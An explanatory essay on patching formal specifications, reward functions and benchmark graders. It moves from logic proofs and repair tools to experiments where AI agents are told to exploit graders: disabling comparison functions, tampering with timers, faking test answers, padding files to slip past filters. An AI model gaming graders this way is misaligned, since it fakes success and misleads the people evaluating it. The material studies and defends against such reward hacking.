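A simpler proof applies directly to patching. Let X be the set of behaviors available to the optimizer, I the set the author wants, and Sₖ the set the specification allows after k patches. The remaining exploits, Eₖ, are the behaviors in both X and Sₖ but not in I. Suppose there are n of them at the start, and make four assumptions:

- X is finite and doesn't change.
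- The adversary is exhaustive, so it finds an exploit whenever one remains.
- The author correctly recognizes each exploit.
- The author adds a clause, joined by ∧, that forbids the exploit and nothing in I.

In each round, the adversary returns some exploit x from Eₖ. The new clause forbids x, and because the author added it with ∧, it doesn't allow anything that the specification used to forbid. Every remaining exploit was therefore in Eₖ already, and x is gone:

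|Eₖ₊₁| ≤ |Eₖ| − 1

The count starts at n and falls by at least one each round, so it reaches zero within n rounds. One more search then confirms that nothing is left. If the original specification allowed every available behavior in I, the final one allows those behaviors and no others in X.

The order in which the optimizer finds exploits doesn't matter. Even if it moved to the most similar remaining exploit after every patch, as Yudkowsky expects, it would still run out of them.

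But n can be very large. A plan of 20 yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions. If half of them are exploits, the loop takes 524,288 rounds when each clause removes only one exploit, but at most 20 when each clause removes at least half of those that remain. How many exploits each clause removes therefore matters far more than whether n is finite.

The loop may end sooner if the author's clauses are too broad. A clause that forbids everything removes all the exploits in one round, but it also removes everything the author wanted. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how well patching went unless someone also checks what the patches forbid.

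New abilities enlarge X, so a specification that was free of exploits can come to have some even if nobody changes it. Suppose the robot gains new behaviors, m of which are exploits that the existing clauses allow. The old exploits stay forbidden, but the loop may need up to m more rounds. If the robot keeps gaining abilities, the limit on the total number of rounds becomes n + m₁ + m₂ + …, which can grow forever. The AI in Yudkowsky's story gains options in this way, so the story is consistent with the proof.

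### What "and" guarantees

The bound holds because any run that satisfies φ ∧ ψ also satisfies φ, so adding the clause ψ can't create an exploit. The new clause can still lead an optimizer to use an existing exploit that it hadn't used before because something else scored better, and that exploit may look new to the specification's author.

Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals* (Baral and Zhao, 2008) treats it as a limitation, because people often need to relax an instruction after giving it. In the paper's example, John asks an office agent to bring him coffee, then remembers that the coffee machine may be broken and says that tea will do if it is. He then says that he still wants coffee if a new machine has arrived. Later he adds that any tea should be very hot and come with extra sugar. Baral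 and Zhao design a language in which he can add each change as a separate rule, and a procedure translates the result into ordinary temporal logic.

Exceptions lack the protection that ∧ provides. After John's first one, the specification becomes:

F ((¬broken → coffee) ∧ (broken → tea) ∧ F back)

The revised order requires the agent, at some step, to have coffee if the machine works or tea if it is broken, and to come back then or later. John intended this exception, but it creates an exploit. If tea is much less work, the agent could now break the coffee machine and bring tea, which his original order would not have allowed.

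An assumption can have the same effect. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, imagine a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. If the coach also makes the promise conditional on a dry field, it becomes easier still to keep, because flooding the field now works too. The extra condition uses "and", but on the left of the arrow, where it loosens the promise:

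(no-injury ∧ dry-field) → win

Automated tools find such solutions too. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must grant every request, on the assumption that users keep making requests but never repeat one before the system grants it. If the system never grants anything, users can't meet both conditions, so the assumption fails and the system satisfies its specification by doing nothing. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) notes that synthesis tools regularly produce systems that violate their assumptions.

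Rewriting a clause can tighten a specification in one place and loosen it in another. *ConVer* (2026) has a language model write contracts that each state what one function in a program should do. If a function doesn't meet its contract, the model relaxes the contract. If the contracts together are too weak to prove the whole program correct, the model strengthens them. Because some corrections relax contracts and others strengthen them, the argument for the n-round bound doesn't apply. *ConVer* allows up to five rounds of this process and five of a fallback method, and declares the result inconclusive if neither gives an answer.

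Added reward terms also lack this protection. For example, the household robot loses one point per minute and scores 5 for vacuuming. To discourage it from hiding dirt, its owner adds 7 points each time it vacuums the room, which raises the score for vacuuming once to 12. But the robot can also empty its dust bag onto the floor and vacuum again. If this takes 6 minutes, each repetition earns 7 points and loses 6, for a net gain of one. Before the change, each repetition would have lost the robot 6 points.

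### The coffee robot

The owner of another robot wants a full cup of coffee on the desk. The cup starts empty in the kitchen. The robot knows six plans and always chooses the one that takes the least effort among those the specification allows. The owner begins with F desk, which means the robot has a cup at the desk at some step, and adds a clause whenever the result is wrong. In the clauses, "filled" means someone has filled the cup, and "full" means the cup is full at the current step.

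| Round | Clause added | Cheapest plan still allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | F desk | Carry the empty cup to the desk | 4 |
| 1 | F filled | Fill the cup with water, tip it out, carry the cup | 7 |
| 2 | G ¬tipped | Fill the cup and spill the water on the floor by driving too fast | 8 |
| 3 | G ¬floor-wet | Spill the water into a tray instead | 9 |
| 4 | F (desk ∧ full) | Bring a full cup of water | 11 |
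| 5 | F (desk ∧ full ∧ coffee) | Bring a full cup of coffee | 12 |

All six plans satisfy F desk, so every exploit in the table was available from the beginning. The robot did not choose the later ones at first because they had higher costs. Each clause removes only one of the five exploits, so the loop takes five rounds, the most the bound allows.

The position of the brackets matters in round 4. F desk ∧ F filled is true even if the robot empties the cup before it reaches the desk, because the two events can happen at different times. F (desk ∧ full) requires the cup to be at the desk and full at the same step.

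In round 4, it is easy to write G full by mistake when trying to say "the cup should be full". G full requires a full cup at every step, including the first, when the cup is empty, so no plan can satisfy it. An adversary that searches only for exploits would find none, and the loop would appear to have succeeded. G (desk → full) avoids this problem, but the owner violates it by drinking the coffee.

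Rozier and Vardi (2011), in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*, point out that a specification must contain an error if no run can satisfy it or if every run does. They recommend repeating the check as writers add and refine properties. One method uses a model checker, a program that tests whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. The writer gives it a model that allows every possible run and checks whether all of them violate the specification. If they don't, the model checker returns a run that satisfies the specification.

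This check would catch G full only if the specification also said that the cup starts empty. Otherwise the model checker could return a run in which the cup is full from the start. A specification can also pass the check even if the robot can't guarantee that it will be met. For example, some runs satisfy G ¬floor-wet, but a colleague might drop a glass of water. Rozier and Vardi mention a stronger test that would detect this problem, but it takes much more computation.

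The clause G ¬tipped later blocks something the owner wants. Suppose the cup is full of yesterday's coffee one morning. The owner would like the robot to pour it into the sink and refill the cup, but the clause forbids that. Bringing the stale coffee satisfies every clause, so the robot does that. If the owner then requires fresh coffee, the robot can empty the cup in the nearest unblocked way, by shaking the old coffee out into a tray without tipping the cup or wetting the floor.

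The owner could instead allow an exception by replacing G ¬tipped with G (tipped → stale), which lets the robot tip the cup only when the drink in it is stale. Baral and Zhao motivate *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification* with this kind of case, in which an agent starts with the goal of keeping some condition true at all times and the condition later turns out to need exceptions. Allowing the exception right after round 2 would have been risky, because the robot could have filled the cup, waited for the water to go stale, tipped it out and delivered the empty cup. After round 5 that plan no longer works, because the robot must still arrive with a full cup of coffee.

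The owner could have avoided most of these rounds by adding F (desk ∧ full) as soon as the empty cup appeared. That clause states what should be true when the cup arrives, whereas the clauses in rounds 1 to 3 deal with ways the cup might end up empty. It would have ruled out the first four plans together. The robot would then have brought water, and the coffee clause would have finished the job in the second round instead of the fifth. The specification would also never have contained G ¬tipped, so the robot could have poured away stale coffee.

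Both specifications can fail when the robot gains new abilities. Suppose it learns to open the door to the next office, where a colleague has just made coffee. Taking the colleague's full cup costs 6 and satisfies every clause in the table, so the owner has to add a clause about whose coffee it is.

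## Tools that repair formal specifications from counterexamples

The coffee robot can't guarantee a dry floor, because a colleague might drop a glass of water. Engineers who generate controllers from temporal logic often run into this problem, and some repair tools handle it by adding assumptions about how the robot's surroundings will behave. Other tools repair models of software designs, infer the limits an existing machine stays within, or help a person write a reward function. All of them run some version of the patching loop. How much their success rates mean depends largely on who or what decides that a behavior is wrong.

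### Assumptions about the environment

A synthesis tool treats a specification as a game between the system it is designing and the *environment*, which is everything the system doesn't control. The specification is *realizable* if some system can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Many tools use *GR(1)*, short for generalized reactivity (1), a restricted form of temporal logic for which a computer can answer this question in polynomial time. A GR(1) specification has the form

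assumptions → guarantees

The assumptions limit what the environment may do, and the guarantees state what the system must do in return.

If the specification is unrealizable, the environment has a *counterstrategy*, a plan that keeps to the assumptions and makes every system break a guarantee. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this counterstrategy to repair the specification. Their program finds a formula that holds whenever the environment follows the plan, and adds the formula's negation as an assumption. If the specification is still unrealizable, the program computes a new counterstrategy and tries again.

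A counterstrategy differs from an exploit because it shows that the specification is too strict. The repair adds a condition to the left of the arrow, which loosens the specification, just as the dry-field condition made the coach's promise easier to keep.

### One refinement step in full

Alur and colleagues use a small controller that receives two signals, *request* and *clear*, and sends two, *grant* and *valid*. Its specification has four guarantees and, at first, no assumptions. In the formulas, X means "at the next step" and ∨ means "or".

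| Guarantee | Reading |
|---|---|
| G (request → X F grant) | After every request, a grant comes at the next step or later. |
| G ((clear ∨ grant) → X ¬grant) | No grant comes right after a clear signal or another grant. |
| G (clear → ¬valid) | While clear is on, valid is off. |
| G F (grant ∧ valid) | Valid grants keep coming, however long the controller runs. |

The environment can defeat any controller by leaving request and clear on forever. The third guarantee then keeps valid off, so a valid grant never comes. The program can rule out this strategy by assuming G F ¬request, which means that request is off infinitely often. But the environment still has a counterstrategy, in which it leaves clear on forever and turns request off now and then.

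The new counterstrategy has four states. Both signals are on in three of them. In the other, which every run reaches, clear is on and request is off. Every run therefore satisfies

F (clear ∧ ¬request)

The negation of this formula is the new assumption:

G ¬(clear ∧ ¬request), or equivalently G (clear → request)

One candidate assumption allows the clear signal only while there is a request, so an environment that respects it can't follow the counterstrategy. The program generates other candidates by negating two further kinds of statement: that some condition eventually holds forever, and that one condition directly follows another at some point.

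One successful repair combines three assumptions: request is off infinitely often, clear is off whenever request is off, and clear is also off at the step after that. Clear is therefore off for two steps in a row whenever request is off, so the controller can issue a valid grant at the second step unless it has just issued one. Because request is off infinitely often, the controller can keep issuing valid grants.

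Another repair that the program returns combines the assumptions G (clear → request) and G (clear → ¬request). Each assumption looks harmless alone, but together they mean that clear never comes on. The controller can then meet its guarantees because the signal that caused the trouble is gone. Alur and colleagues point out that this may not be what the designer intended. The program accepts the repair because it checks only that the assumptions don't contradict the rest of the specification and that some controller can meet the guarantees.

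### Whether the new assumptions are true

In one case study, Alur and colleagues took the specification of a bus, a shared channel that connects the parts of a chip, and deleted the assumption that the bus keeps becoming ready for new transfers. The program recovered the deleted assumption from one counterstrategy and five candidates. A wider search, which processed five counterstrategies, also returned a repair under which one device never requests the bus after the first step. Another repair combined the deleted assumption with an unnecessary condition. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) explains that such conditions remain because the usual search keeps adding assumptions without checking whether fewer would be enough.

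For the bus, the program found the known right answer, but someone still had to pick it out of the list. The other case study, a lift, had no known right answer. The lift serves three floors and may move up only if someone is pressing a button. The designer also requires it to keep visiting every floor, which it can't do if nobody ever presses a button. The program processed one counterstrategy and produced two repairs. The first assumes that people keep pressing buttons, and the second assumes that whenever no button is pressed at one step, someone presses one at the next. Alur and colleagues prefer the first, which is more plausible. But perhaps the designer wanted the lift to visit every floor even when the building is empty, in which case the mistake is the rule about moving up. The program can't produce that repair, because it can only add assumptions.

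An earlier method by Li, Dworkin and Seshia depends even more on the user, who has to write templates for the assumptions. Alur and colleagues calculate that a suitable template for the lift's three buttons would produce eight candidates, only one of which describes the counterstrategy.

If an assumption is false while the system is running, the guarantees no longer apply. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a mine pump whose specification assumes "for simplicity" that methane and high water never occur together, though in a real mine they may. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair a robot's controller after its environment violates an assumption.

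*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) gives an example in which weakening the assumption, the obvious response, goes too far. A system receives signals a and b and must keep turning on its output c. It can do this if a or b is on at every step, or if a keeps coming on. The natural assumption that covers both cases, that a or b keeps coming on, also allows the environment to leave a off and turn b on at every other step. The system's other guarantees then forbid c at every step. The only complete repair is to give up part of the guarantees.

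### Repairing models of software designs

Alloy is a specification language for software designs. An Alloy model contains *facts*, which the author takes as given, and often *assertions*, which should follow from the facts. The Alloy Analyzer searches all examples up to a chosen size for one that satisfies the facts but violates an assertion.

*Towards More Dependable Specifications*, by Hasan, Alhanahnah and colleagues, describes a faulty model of a hotel. Its check-in rule requires that the guest hold no keys, which stops anyone from renting a second room. The rule should require only that the guest not already have the key that the hotel is about to issue. This fault is over-restriction, so a search for unwanted behavior would not reveal it, and finding it requires someone who knows that hotels let people rent two rooms.

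*ICEBAR*, by Gutiérrez Brida, Regis and colleagues, uses the model's own assertions and similar checks as the standard for a repair. It runs an older program, ARepair, which edits the model until it passes a set of tests, and then uses the Analyzer to look for a counterexample to the result. If the Analyzer finds one, ICEBAR turns it into another test, discards the failed repair and runs ARepair again on the original model, so patches don't pile up the way they did for the coffee robot.

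The evaluation used 1,936 faulty models that students had written for exercises and 38 harder ones from various sources. A repair counted as correct if the Analyzer found no difference between it and a correct version of the model.

| Result | 1,936 student models | 38 harder models |
|---|---|---|
| ARepair alone, correct | 185 | 9 |
| ARepair alone, passed its tests but wrong | 1,492 | 18 |
| ICEBAR, correct | 1,051 | 21 |
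| Average number of ARepair runs within ICEBAR | 6 | 38 |

ARepair had about 40 automatically generated tests per model, and on the student models 89 percent of its repairs passed every test but were still wrong. ICEBAR did much better with about 10 tests per student model. When Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues gave ARepair the same number of random tests, it repaired only 11 of the 1,936 models. This is strong evidence that counterexamples make far better tests than random examples. But they take longer to collect, about 15 minutes per student model compared with half a minute for ARepair alone.

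The Analyzer produces no counterexample when a model rules out a situation that its author expects to be possible. ICEBAR, a tool by Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues, then builds an example another way and guesses that the author would want to allow it. If that guess doesn't lead to a repair, ICEBAR tries the opposite one. On the harder models, 71 percent of the successful repairs relied on at least one guess. The developers considered asking the author instead, but decided that this would "seriously undermine automation". ICEBAR shows the author its guesses afterwards.

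A correct repair can still be hard to read. One student's model includes a relation called adj, and the correct clause says that nothing is linked to itself:

no (iden & adj)

The student had written "no ~adj.adj", which forbids every link. ICEBAR's repair was

no (~(~(iden & adj))).adj

The symbol ~ reverses a relation, so this formula needlessly reverses one twice and then adds a redundant step. It means the same as the correct clause, but an author judging the next patch will probably have more trouble with it.

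Other tools search differently and succeed about as often. BeAFix tries every small edit up to a limit and repaired 51 percent of the student models, while ICEBAR repaired 54 percent. The two tools often succeeded on different models, and between them they repaired 65 percent. *ATR* (Zheng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used repair templates, guided by both counterexamples and examples that satisfy the properties, and repaired 66.3 percent of 1,974 models.

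All these figures depend on having a correct version to compare against. Someone writing a new model has only the assertions, and a repair can satisfy all of them and still be wrong if they leave something out. ICEBAR's success rate therefore doesn't measure how likely an accepted repair of a new model is to match the writer's intent.

### Repair by language models

Hasan and colleagues compared language models with ARepair, ICEBAR, BeAFix and ATR on the same two collections. Language models prompted over several rounds outperformed the older tools on the smaller collection and roughly matched the best of them on the student models. The highest repair rate, 85.5 percent, came from using an older tool to locate the fault and a language model to rewrite the faulty part. Repairs by ATR, ICEBAR and BeAFix were more similar to the reference versions, especially on the student models. A repair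 can be correct without resembling the reference, because two very different formulas can mean the same thing, but a small change is usually easier for an author to check.

*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a research review, is less encouraging. It cites an evaluation by Hasan and others in which language models were good at fixing syntax but struggled with errors of meaning, and it advises against relying on them to repair Alloy models. The better results, including the 85.5 percent, may come from systems that don't leave the whole job to the language model. The review describes another such system, LaM4Inv, which looks for conditions that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. A language model proposes the conditions, a solver checks them, and any counterexamples go into the next prompt.

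Benchmarks can also make language models look better than they are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) left out earlier results in which the model could read comments beginning with "Fix:", because someone with an unsolved problem wouldn't have them. Other comments can give the answer away too. Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues print an example linked-list model with the comment "Correct" above its sound parts and "Underconstraint" above the faulty one.

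### Mining requirements by trying to break them

Sometimes engineers have a working machine but no precise specification for it. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) start with a template such as "the speed always stays below ___ and the engine speed always stays below ___". A program fills in the strictest numbers that fit the simulations so far. A second program, the *falsifier*, searches for inputs, such as throttle and brake settings, that make the simulated machine exceed those numbers. Each time it finds some, the first program relaxes the numbers to fit the new simulation, and the loop ends when the falsifier finds no more.

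For a simulated car transmission, limits of 120 miles per hour and 4,500 revolutions per minute were false. The loop arrived at 155 miles per hour and 4,858 revolutions per minute after 255 simulations. On an industrial diesel engine model with more than 4,000 components, the falsifier found counterexamples to seven proposed limits on peak air-intake pressure but none to the eighth. That took 7,000 simulations over 13 hours.

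The numbers that survive depend on the falsifier. Jin and colleagues looked for the shortest time the transmission stays in second gear after shifting into it. One falsifier gave 1.79 seconds, but another found a case in which the transmission left second gear after about 0.1 seconds. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because they could restrict the inputs more sensibly for the second falsifier. Still, anyone who had used only the first would have accepted a requirement that was wrong by a factor of more than ten.

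Jin and colleagues have no reference specification to represent the designers' intent. They check proposed requirements against what the machine does, which may not be what its designers want. When they tried to find out how quickly the engine's pressure settles, the proposed settling time grew over four rounds until it nearly reached the end of the simulation, because the pressure kept oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, and Jin and colleagues traced it to a wrong number in a lookup table. Without the designers, the loop would only have produced an accurate description of a faulty engine.

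### Choosing test environments for a reward designer

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) leave both the judging and the patching to a person. A designer writes a reward function for a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. A program then proposes a new traffic situation, the designer writes a reward that works there too, and the process repeats.

The program chooses situations by building on inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It treats each reward the designer writes as evidence about the true reward w, and looks for the situation M from which it expects to learn the most:

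information from M = H(w) − expected H(w after the designer's answer for M)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose four candidate rewards are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. If all four would make the car drive the same way in some situation, the designer's answer provides no information. If two would make it overtake and two would make it slow down, a reliable answer eliminates half the candidates and provides 1 bit. The program therefore tends to find situations in which the current reward might be wrong, even though it doesn't search for failures directly.

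The designer can either revise one reward to cover every situation so far or write a separate reward for each new situation and let the program combine the evidence. Writing separate rewards is less work, according to earlier research that He and Dragan cite, and it avoids the risk that a patch for one situation worsens the car's behavior in another.

He and Dragan first tested the method on simulated designers, whose true reward they had fixed in advance. The method improved the car's driving in new situations faster than choosing test situations at random or picking those with the most crowded traffic. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

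He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the true reward this time, so they counted how often the resulting cars failed seven automatic tests, such as tests for collisions and leaving the road. The rewards that experts wrote with the program's help led to the fewest failures on average. The experts all came from the researchers' institution and the driving task was simple, so this is modest evidence about real cars. The method also assumes that the situations available during design include the kinds the car will meet later.

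The car could pass all seven tests and still drive badly. Tailgating and narrowly missing another vehicle broke none of them, and some of the situations that the experts rated as the clearest failures contained no violations. For this reason, He and Dragan advise against choosing test situations by counting violations, since such a search looks only for mistakes that someone has already thought to write a test for. They describe the practice as common in industry.

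## Experiments on patching programs that check an agent's work

Test programs that grade AI agents also check only what someone thought to include. A typical task comes with a plain-language instruction, a reference solution that proves the task is possible, and a test program, or *grader*, that runs after the agent finishes. The instruction roughly conveys the author's intent, but the grader determines the score. The grader is therefore the specification, and S contains every behavior after which it reports success.

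Some of the exploits in S are bad work that the grader accepts. Zeng and colleagues describe a task that required a script to diagnose failing disks. One agent's script passed even though it used names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd" instead of the diagnostic data. Other exploits interfere with the grading, like the one that replaced the KernelBench clock. Interference is easy when the grader runs in the same *container* (a sealed-off software environment) as the agent, because the agent can alter the files and programs that the grader relies on.

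Zeng and colleagues told three AI models to cheat on 1,860 tasks without seeing the graders, and the models succeeded on 409, or 22 percent. An earlier paper by Zhong and colleagues, which shares several authors with Zeng's, reported the same number of successful attacks but counted successes on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Isolating the grader, then patching it

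Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker AI model can prepare graders for stronger ones. They used Terminal Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attacked the graders and repaired them. Stronger models that had taken no part in the patching then attacked the repaired graders.

The process starts with a structural repair. A program runs the reference solution in a disposable container and records which files the solution changes. From then on, the grader runs in a separate, fresh container that receives only the files on a list based on those changes. The agent can no longer edit the grader directly, but it can still submit bad work, or files that disrupt the grading when the grader opens or runs them. The first list is broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder, though later patches can shorten it.

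The patching loop then runs for up to 15 rounds. In each round, the attacking model can read the grader and the file list and gets three attempts. If a judge model confirms an exploit, the repairing model receives a description of it, along with some honest solutions that must keep working. The repairing model may edit the grader, the file list or the agent's container.

Every patch must pass three checks:

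- A reviewing model compares the grader before and after. It rejects patches that remove real tests, hide them, or demand more numerical precision than the task does.
- The new grader must accept every honest solution in store.
- A fresh agent that sees only the original instruction must solve the task.

If a patch fails, the repairing model sees why and tries again. An accepted patch becomes the target of the next round.

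Testing a patch with the fresh agent can reveal mistakes that testing it with the stored solutions does not. One task asks for a command-line program that classifies images. A patch shortened the file list, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The fresh agent then wrote a program that needed a file the patch had removed from the list, so its honest solution failed. The repairing model put that file back and kept the rest of the patch.

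### Results on Terminal Bench

Zeng and colleagues report two main measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which an attacker earns full credit without doing the task. The *legitimate solve rate* is the share of attempts in which an agent told to do the task properly still passes. They used 102 tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the results don't show how common exploits are in general.

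Claude Opus 5 was the most successful of the three stronger attackers. On each task, it made three attempts with no help, three with descriptions of eight published exploits, and three in which it could see the current grader.

| Version of the graders | Legitimate solve rate | Attacks without help | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with sight of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
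| After isolation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

An agent taking a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, doesn't normally see the grader, so the final 12.1 percent is closer to what a benchmark's owner would face today. The 63.1 percent indicates the risk from attackers that know or can guess how the grading works. When it could see the final graders, Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6 percent of the tasks.

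When the attacker could see the grader, the first two rounds of patching lowered the success rate by almost 10 percentage points each, and later rounds lowered it by about one point each. At the pace of the last five rounds, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds, and that pace might not hold. The other two attackers succeeded less often than Opus 5 but also kept finding exploits. When they could see the final graders, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 49.3 percent of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.2 percent.

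### How much isolation helps

Isolation and patching worked far better together than separately. When Opus 5 could read the grader, isolation alone reduced its success rate from 99.3 to 96.1 percent, 15 rounds of patching alone reduced it to 92.8 percent, and the two together reduced it to 63.1 percent. A likely reason is that an attacker who can replace the grader's tools doesn't need to get past its checks. Isolation prevents most such replacements, so the attacker has to face the checks that patching improves.

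The eight published exploits all tamper with programs or scripts used in grading. Isolation alone cut their success rate from 95.4 to 18.3 percent, while fifteen rounds of patching without isolation cut it only to 82.0 percent. The drop from isolation is good evidence for structural repair, because nobody had to show the system any of these exploits first.

On KernelBench, isolation also moved the timing into a separate process, so an agent could no longer tamper with the clock. Opus 5's success rate without help fell from 93.1 to 3.1 percent, and patching then reduced it to zero. But when Opus 5 could see the grader, it still succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts after patching.

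The results were weaker on SETA, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks. Opus 5's success rate without help fell from 90.1 to 62.8 percent after isolation and to 35.1 percent after patching. Legitimate solving also declined more, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate falling from 92.5 to 84.5 percent.

Patching also worked better when the attacking model could see the grader. When Zeng and colleagues hid the grader from it during patching, Opus 5 later succeeded against the finished graders in 91.2 percent of attempts in which Opus 5 could see them, compared with 63.1 percent when the attacking model had seen the grader. A weak attacking model can therefore make up for some of its weakness by having more information than the agents it stands in for.

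### One repair compared with many rounds

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the repeated rounds are necessary. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated version of each task, in at most 45 attempts, and then made a single repair. They did this with and without the three checks, and ran the full loop without checks.

| Method, after isolation | Legitimate solve rate | Attacks without help | Attacks with sight of the grader |
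|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| 15 rounds, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| 15 rounds, without checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

With checks, the full loop left far fewer exploits than the single repair. It also cost more, an estimated $1.45 per task compared with $0.24, so some of the difference may come from the extra work. But the loop already did better than the single repair with checks by its second round, after at most six attacks per task.

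Graders patched without checks are harder to exploit, partly because they reject more solutions of every kind, including legitimate ones. Over 15 rounds, dropping the checks lowered the success rate of attacks with sight by 5.6 points and the legitimate solve rate by 20 points. Most of the drop in the legitimate solve rate came in the first two rounds, which brought it down to 74.8 percent. Removing any single check left the legitimate solve rate at 87.6 percent or higher, so the checks overlap.

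On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues' final grader stopped every attack they tried but also rejected every honest solution. In an earlier round, the repairing model had identified its patch as too strict and narrowed it, and the grader then accepted 94 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions. But the tasks shared their patches, and the next update copied the strict version back from other tasks. After the researchers showed the repairing model an honest solution that the grader had rejected, it relaxed two restrictions. The grader then accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions and 92 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, and it still stopped all the attacks.

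### A chain of exploits on one task

In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must correct a faulty calculation in Astropy, an astronomy software library. Zeng and colleagues trace what the attacking model did after isolation, when the file list still covered the whole working folder.

| Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|
| Hand in altered tests that replace the real ones | Accept only the file that needed correcting, and add tests that belong to the grader |
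| Disable the library function that compares results with the right answers | Give the grader its own comparison function |
| Overwrite the new comparison function | Write the comparisons directly into the tests |
| Make up answers for the test cases, skip tests or end the run early | Check the answers independently and require every test to run |

The first three exploits are closely related, since each makes a wrong answer pass by disabling the comparison. Yudkowsky predicts this pattern. When the attacker could no longer disable the comparison, it switched to making up answers and avoiding the tests, which are less similar to the earlier exploits.

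This chain seems to have ended. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on the final version, even though it could see the grader. It succeeded in all three attempts on the version with a single repair, which still relied on the library's comparison function. The attacks collected for that repair apparently hadn't exposed this weakness, perhaps because an attacker that can replace the tests has no reason to disable the comparison. The coffee robot's later exploits similarly stayed hidden because easier ones were still available.

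A loop can also stop too soon. On a KernelBench task about calculating averages, the attacking model failed three times after the fifth patch, so the loop ended and the grader was classed as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit. It moved the calculation to the computer's main processor, so the timer, which counted only work on the graphics processor, missed it.

### BenchJack

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more benchmarks with fewer rounds of patching. Their program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for eight kinds of flaw, and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. BenchJack earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks.

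Another coding agent then patched each benchmark. The original exploits almost always stopped working, but BenchJack searched again and often found new ones.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Exploitable tasks at first | After one patch and a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 100% | 23% |
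| NetArena | Managing networks | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Typing commands | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 100% | 100% |

The exploitable share fell by more than half on only the first four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues kept patching those four, and after three rounds the share was below 10 percent on all of them and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

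Some of the new exploits were minimal changes to the old ones. OSWorld includes impossible tasks, where the right response is to declare failure. An agent could earn the points for these tasks by declaring failure immediately, so the patch required at least three other actions first. The next exploit waited three times and then declared failure. On SkillsBench, the patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the next exploit padded its files to just over that size. Both new exploits fell just outside what the patch banned, as expected from the boundary argument.

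### Bugs and design choices

Wang and colleagues explain the uneven results by distinguishing ordinary bugs from unsafe designs. A text-matching rule that accepts a long list of guesses is a bug that a programmer can correct. Letting the agent and the grader share a container is a design choice. A patch can ban one way of tampering, but the agent still has the access that made tampering possible. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". In their results, the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the data the grader read came from outside the agent's control.

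On the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the patch mostly banned particular kinds of files and parsed the test results more strictly, and 80 percent of tasks remained exploitable. On SWE-bench Pro, another software repair benchmark, the patch also made the working files read-only, cut off the network and moved the scoring outside the container. After that patch, 23 percent of tasks were still exploitable, but none of the 465 tasks in languages other than Python were.

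The SWE-bench Pro patch also complicates the distinction, because in it a coding agent undid part of an unsafe design. Zeng and colleagues automated the same kind of change on Terminal Bench. Wang and colleagues had left that benchmark's shared container in place, and 95 percent of its tasks had stayed exploitable. Fixing an unsafe design therefore doesn't always require people to rebuild the benchmark by hand, but it does require changing what the agent can reach, which a list of banned actions doesn't do.

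Even good isolation leaves some exploits. MLE-bench draws on public machine learning contests, and an agent with internet access could look up many of the answers in the original data. Zhong and colleagues mention a task in which an agent must erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, no test of the result can distinguish this from ordinary deletion. To detect the difference, the benchmark's owner would have to change where the task runs or what the grader can observe.

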